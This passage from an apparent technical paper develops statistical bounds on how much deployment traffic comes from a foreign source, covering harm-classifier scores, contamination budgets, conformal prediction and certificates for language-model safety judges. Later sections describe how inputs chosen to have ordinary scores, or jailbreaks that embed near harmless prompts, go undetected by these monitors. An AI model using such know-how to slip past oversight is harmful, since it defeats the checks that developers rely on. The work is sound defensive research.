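KS(F, G) ≤ sup |F_n(t) − G_m(t)| + r_n + r_m.

If 0.10 is the largest gap in the harm-classifier example, the KS distance lies between 0.052 and 0.148. Such bounds are useful for questions about the score alone. For instance, at most 0.15 + 0.033 = 18.3% of deployment prompts score above t, so a team that sends these prompts to human reviewers knows how many reviewers it might need.

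ε can be larger than 0.148, because the KS distance between F and G is ε times the KS distance between H and F, which is unknown. If all the foreign prompts are jailbreaks and 60% of them score above t, ε is 0.18. If the foreign prompts' scores follow F exactly, the KS distance between F and G is zero whatever ε is.

The contamination fraction for a coarse score also has an upper bound. Blanchard and colleagues note that their theorem doesn't apply when the data can take only finitely many values. Suppose the developer records only whether a prompt scores above t. Low scores are at least (0.85 − 0.033)/(0.95 + 0.015) = 0.847 times as common in deployment as in training, and high scores are more common in deployment. So ε_min for this two-valued score is at most 0.153. This is below the true fraction of 0.18 because passing from inputs to a score can lower the fraction. A lower bound for the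 score is therefore also a lower bound for the inputs, but the same isn't true of an upper bound.

### Assumptions that restore an upper bound

Knowledge about the foreign source is probably the most practical addition. Suppose the developer is willing to assume that at least half of the foreign prompts score above t. The share of high scores is at most 0.183 in deployment and at least 0.035 in training, so

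ε ≤ (0.183 − 0.035)/(0.5 − 0.035) ≈ 0.32.

The assumption is reasonable for a campaign that reuses known jailbreaks but not for a new population of ordinary users, and it cannot be confirmed from the two samples.

Inouzhe gives a more technical condition. An upper bound follows if the distance remaining between the two samples after trimming grows at a known minimum rate as the trimming level drops below the true total variation distance. However, the constants in that rate cannot be determined from the data.

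Hore and Barber change the target instead. They add random noise of size h to every data point and measure the total variation distance between the noisy distributions, which they call the blurred distance. An upper bound on it is the blurred distance between the two samples plus

sqrt( (log(1/δ)/2) · (1/n + 1/m) ),

or 0.030 for 10,000 and 2,000 prompts at δ = 0.05. To apply this to text, a developer would first turn each prompt into an embedding vector.

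If h adds too little noise, the samples look completely different even when P = Q, and if it adds too much, any two distributions look alike. Hore and Barber prove that only a narrow range of h avoids both problems when the data spread over a ball of radius 1 in hundreds of dimensions. The range is wider if the data lie near a low-dimensional set, as embeddings may. Even with a good h, a small blurred distance does not show that ε is small, because the blurred distance never exceeds the ordinary one. For example, a jailbreak that differs from a harmless question by a few words may have almost the same embedding, and the noise would then hide the difference.

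### From the fraction to the risk

Let the loss of each input lie between 0 and 1, for example 1 if the model gives a harmful response and 0 otherwise. If the risk is the average loss, the worst-case formula from contamination-robust optimization becomes

risk under Q ≤ (1 − ε) · (risk under P) + ε.

The right side increases with ε, so a safety guarantee of this form needs an upper bound on ε. Inserting a lower bound such as 0.056 does not give an upper bound on the risk.

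Chen and colleagues compare this worst case with two related ones. For a model that gives harmful responses to 2% of training prompts, a change of size 0.05 has the following effects, where p is the risk under P.

| Allowed change | Worst-case risk | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown inputs make up a share ε of deployment | (1 − ε)p + ε | 0.069 |
| A share ε of training inputs disappears | p/(1 − ε) | 0.021 |
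| Any change with total variation at most ε | p + ε | 0.070 |

Almost all the danger comes from adding inputs, since removing some can only concentrate risk that was already there. If a group that sent 1% of the training prompts leaves, ε_min is 1 and the first formula gives a useless ceiling of 1. The second gives 0.02/0.99 = 0.0202. A developer can use the second formula only with outside evidence that nothing new arrived, such as account records, because the samples alone can't put an upper limit on the share that disappeared either.

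### Refuting a contamination budget

Many guarantees assume a ceiling on ε, called the contamination budget. Suppose the risk is 0.001 on training data and the budget is 0.01. The guarantee then bounds the deployment risk at 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 0.011.

If the developer later obtains a lower bound of 0.05, then with 95% confidence the budget of 0.01 is too low. The same lower bound applies to ε_min, so no choice of R can fit the traffic with a weight of only 0.01, and the guarantee of 0.011 is no longer supported. Replacing 0.01 with 0.05 in the formula gives 0.051, but this is not a new guarantee, because the true fraction may be larger than 0.05.

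The result also does not show that harm has risen, only that the developer has lost the justification for the old claim. If exactly 5% of the traffic comes from new users who ask only about recipes and never receive a harmful response, the risk has fallen to 0.00095.

Labeling deployment data can bound the risk without an upper bound on ε. If reviewers check 271 randomly chosen deployment prompts and find no harmful response, the risk is below 0.011 with 95% confidence, whatever ε is. If the risk is still 0.001, the chance that they find none is about 76%. This seems a modest amount of work for yes-or-no harm labels, and a refuted budget is a good reason to do it. Much more work is needed when the promised risk is very small or each label takes an expert an hour.

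The lower bound can rule out a proposed ceiling but cannot confirm one. Blanchard and colleagues point out that their bound can test any prescribed ceiling by rejecting it when the bound exceeds it. A bound of 0.056 rejects a ceiling of 0.05 but not one of 0.10, although the true fraction in the jailbreak version of the example is 0.18. A ceiling may survive the test because it is correct, or because the score is poor or the sample too small.

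### Conformal prediction with a contaminated sample

Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The split version scores how badly the model's predictions fit the true answers on held-out calibration examples, and uses roughly the 90th percentile of these scores as a cutoff. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score is at or below the cutoff. The 90% guarantee holds if the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

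*Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a fraction ε of the calibration examples comes from another source but the new example is clean. The probability that the prediction set contains the right answer falls by at most ε times the KS distance between the clean and foreign scores. If foreign scores tend to be higher than clean ones, this probability does not fall, but the sets become larger than necessary.

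Deployment usually reverses the roles, with clean calibration data and contaminated traffic. The same reasoning then gives coverage of at least

0.90 − KS(F, G),

where F and G are the distributions of the conformal score in calibration and deployment. This is a rare case in which an upper bound on the KS distance is enough for a guarantee, with no need to bound ε. Unfortunately, computing the conformal score requires the right answer. A developer who has right answers for a sample of the deployment data can simply recalibrate on them.

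Later work mostly takes the contamination level as given. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) describes a correction that Rina Foygel Barber and others derived in 2023. When 5% of the calibration data is foreign, a method that targets a miss rate of 0.10 × 0.95 = 9.5% will miss the right answer on at most 10% of clean examples. This limit holds even if every miss falls on a clean example, because 9.5/95 = 10%.

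Now suppose that a comparison with a smaller, trusted sample certifies that at least 20% of the calibration data is foreign. At 20%, the same calculation allows a clean miss rate of 9.5/80, or 11.9%. The 90% guarantee no longer holds, but if the true fraction is close to 20%, the clean miss rate can exceed 10% by only about two percentage points.

The length of the prediction interval is less robust to contamination. Zhang and colleagues bound how much contamination can change the length if the foreign share of the calibration data is below the target miss rate. At a target miss rate of 10%, if foreign examples make up 12% of the data and all have very large scores, the 90th percentile is a foreign score and the interval can be arbitrarily long. A certified fraction of 0.12 would therefore remove the length guarantee at that target.

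### Budgets that also allow small movements

Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, allow every data point to move by up to a distance η and, at the same time, a fraction ρ of the probability to move anywhere. They pass this set of possible shifts through the score, which reduces the problem to one dimension and lets them compute the worst-case coverage exactly. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) restates their result and lists the limit on ρ as an assumption. *When Environments Shift* (2026) uses the same kind of limit for safe planning in changed environments.

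An ordinary lower bound on total variation cannot refute such a budget. If every score rises by 0.001, the total variation distance may be large, but the change is well within a movement allowance of η = 0.02. The DKW bands still provide a test. If the budget holds for the scores, then G(t) ≥ F(t − η) − ρ at every t, and therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ,

ρ ≥ sup [F_n(t − η) − G_m(t)] − r_n − r_m.

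Suppose that 94% of the training scores are at or below t − 0.02 and 85% of the deployment scores are at or below t. The lower bound on ρ is 0.94 − 0.85 − 0.048 = 0.042. This rules out a budget of ρ = 0.01 even after allowing every score to rise by 0.02.

### Tolerances in robust optimization

Chen and colleagues use the risk formula to choose decisions rather than to certify a finished system. When the loss has no maximum, as with the cost of a badly planned inventory, the worst case is infinite. They therefore restrict the foreign inputs to a "bulk" set that contains most of the training distribution, and handle the rest separately. The bulk set consists of inputs whose score is at most some threshold, which they find with a DKW band. With 2,000 scores and δ = 0.05, they can certify that a bulk set leaves out at most a share γ of the training distribution only if γ is at least 0.030.

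Once deployment data arrive, a lower bound can be used to check the ε that they chose by validation. If the bound is above ε, the worst-case guarantee does not cover the deployment data, but the decision may still be good. Their method gave competitive results on several tasks, including text classification under a demographic shift, when ε was treated as a tuning parameter. A poor validation score would be a better reason to change ε than a lower bound that exceeds it.

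### Certificates for language-model judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to judge whether another's responses are safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, certify an upper bound on such a judge's error rate. The bound combines the judge's error on a labeled sample with a penalty that grows with the number of bits used to describe the fine-tuning. A short description leaves little room for the judge to have memorized the sample. In one configuration, the description takes only 80 bits. On BeaverTails, a dataset of about 300,000 labeled prompt-response pairs, the best certified upper bounds for five judges range from 16.9% to 22.6%.

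The certificate assumes that the model under supervision, its sampling settings, its system prompt and the distribution of prompts stay the same. Lamb and colleagues leave distribution shift outside their scope and say that any such change requires a new certificate, computed on labeled data from the new distribution.

The contamination budget here is zero, so any positive lower bound on contamination rules it out. The score should be computed on prompt-response pairs, because a new system prompt changes the responses but not the prompts.

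A budget of exactly zero is hard to defend for real traffic, because with enough data and a good score the lower bound would be positive every month. It seems more sensible to state a small budget from the start and account for it in the certificate. With a budget of 0.01, a certificate of 0.169 becomes 0.99 × 0.169 + 0.01 = 0.177. The developer then needs a new labeled sample only when the lower bound exceeds 0.01, though a lower bound below 0.01 does not confirm that the budget holds.

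### Foreign inputs the score cannot see

If the scores of foreign inputs have the same distribution as those of training inputs, then H = F, and the mixture equation gives G = F for every ε. Even if all of the traffic were foreign, the lower bound would be zero in at least 95% of samples. More data would not help, since ε_min for the scores is zero.

This can happen by accident, when new users differ from old ones in ways unrelated to harm, or by design, when someone who knows how inputs are scored selects ones with ordinary scores. The score distributions only need to match roughly. If 20% of the traffic is foreign and H differs from F by at most 0.1 at any threshold, the gap between F and G is at most 0.02, well below the allowance of 0.048 in the harm-classifier example.

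A richer comparison can also miss large differences. Inouzhe describes densities that oscillate faster and faster around the uniform density. Their total variation distance from it stays at 1/2, while their distance from it under a fixed kernel shrinks to zero.

The developer can respond by monitoring several scores, such as harm, length, language and topic. Foreign inputs then go undetected only if they look ordinary on every score. If the developer fixes the scores in advance and divides δ equally among them, the largest of the resulting lower bounds is a valid lower bound on ε. The next table shows how much dividing δ weakens the bound in the harm-classifier example.

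| Number of scores | Total allowance r_n + r_m | Ratio bound from the harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.056 |
| 10 | 0.059 | 0.044 |
| 100 | 0.069 | 0.034 |
| 1,000 | 0.077 | 0.025 |

The number of prompts needed grows slowly with the number of scores. Keeping the allowance at 0.048 takes about twice as many prompts with 100 scores as with one. Ten well-chosen scores are probably worth using, but a thousand similar ones are not, since each reduces the bound from the others and adds little new information.

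Checking scores one at a time also misses changes in how the scores are related. Suppose long prompts tend to have high harm scores in training and short ones low scores, and the foreign prompts reverse this pattern. Even so, the distributions of length and of harm scores can both stay the same. A score that combines the two would reveal the change, as would a classifier trained on one part of the data and applied to the rest. Training a new classifier on each sample also makes the score harder to anticipate.

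None of this yields an upper bound on ε, because the impossibility theorems apply to any number of scores. Reviewers can still put an upper limit on the risk of harm by labeling a random sample of deployment responses. The sample will include responses to foreign inputs in proportion to their share of the traffic, even if those inputs look ordinary on every score. The resulting limit is as reliable as the reviewers' judgment.
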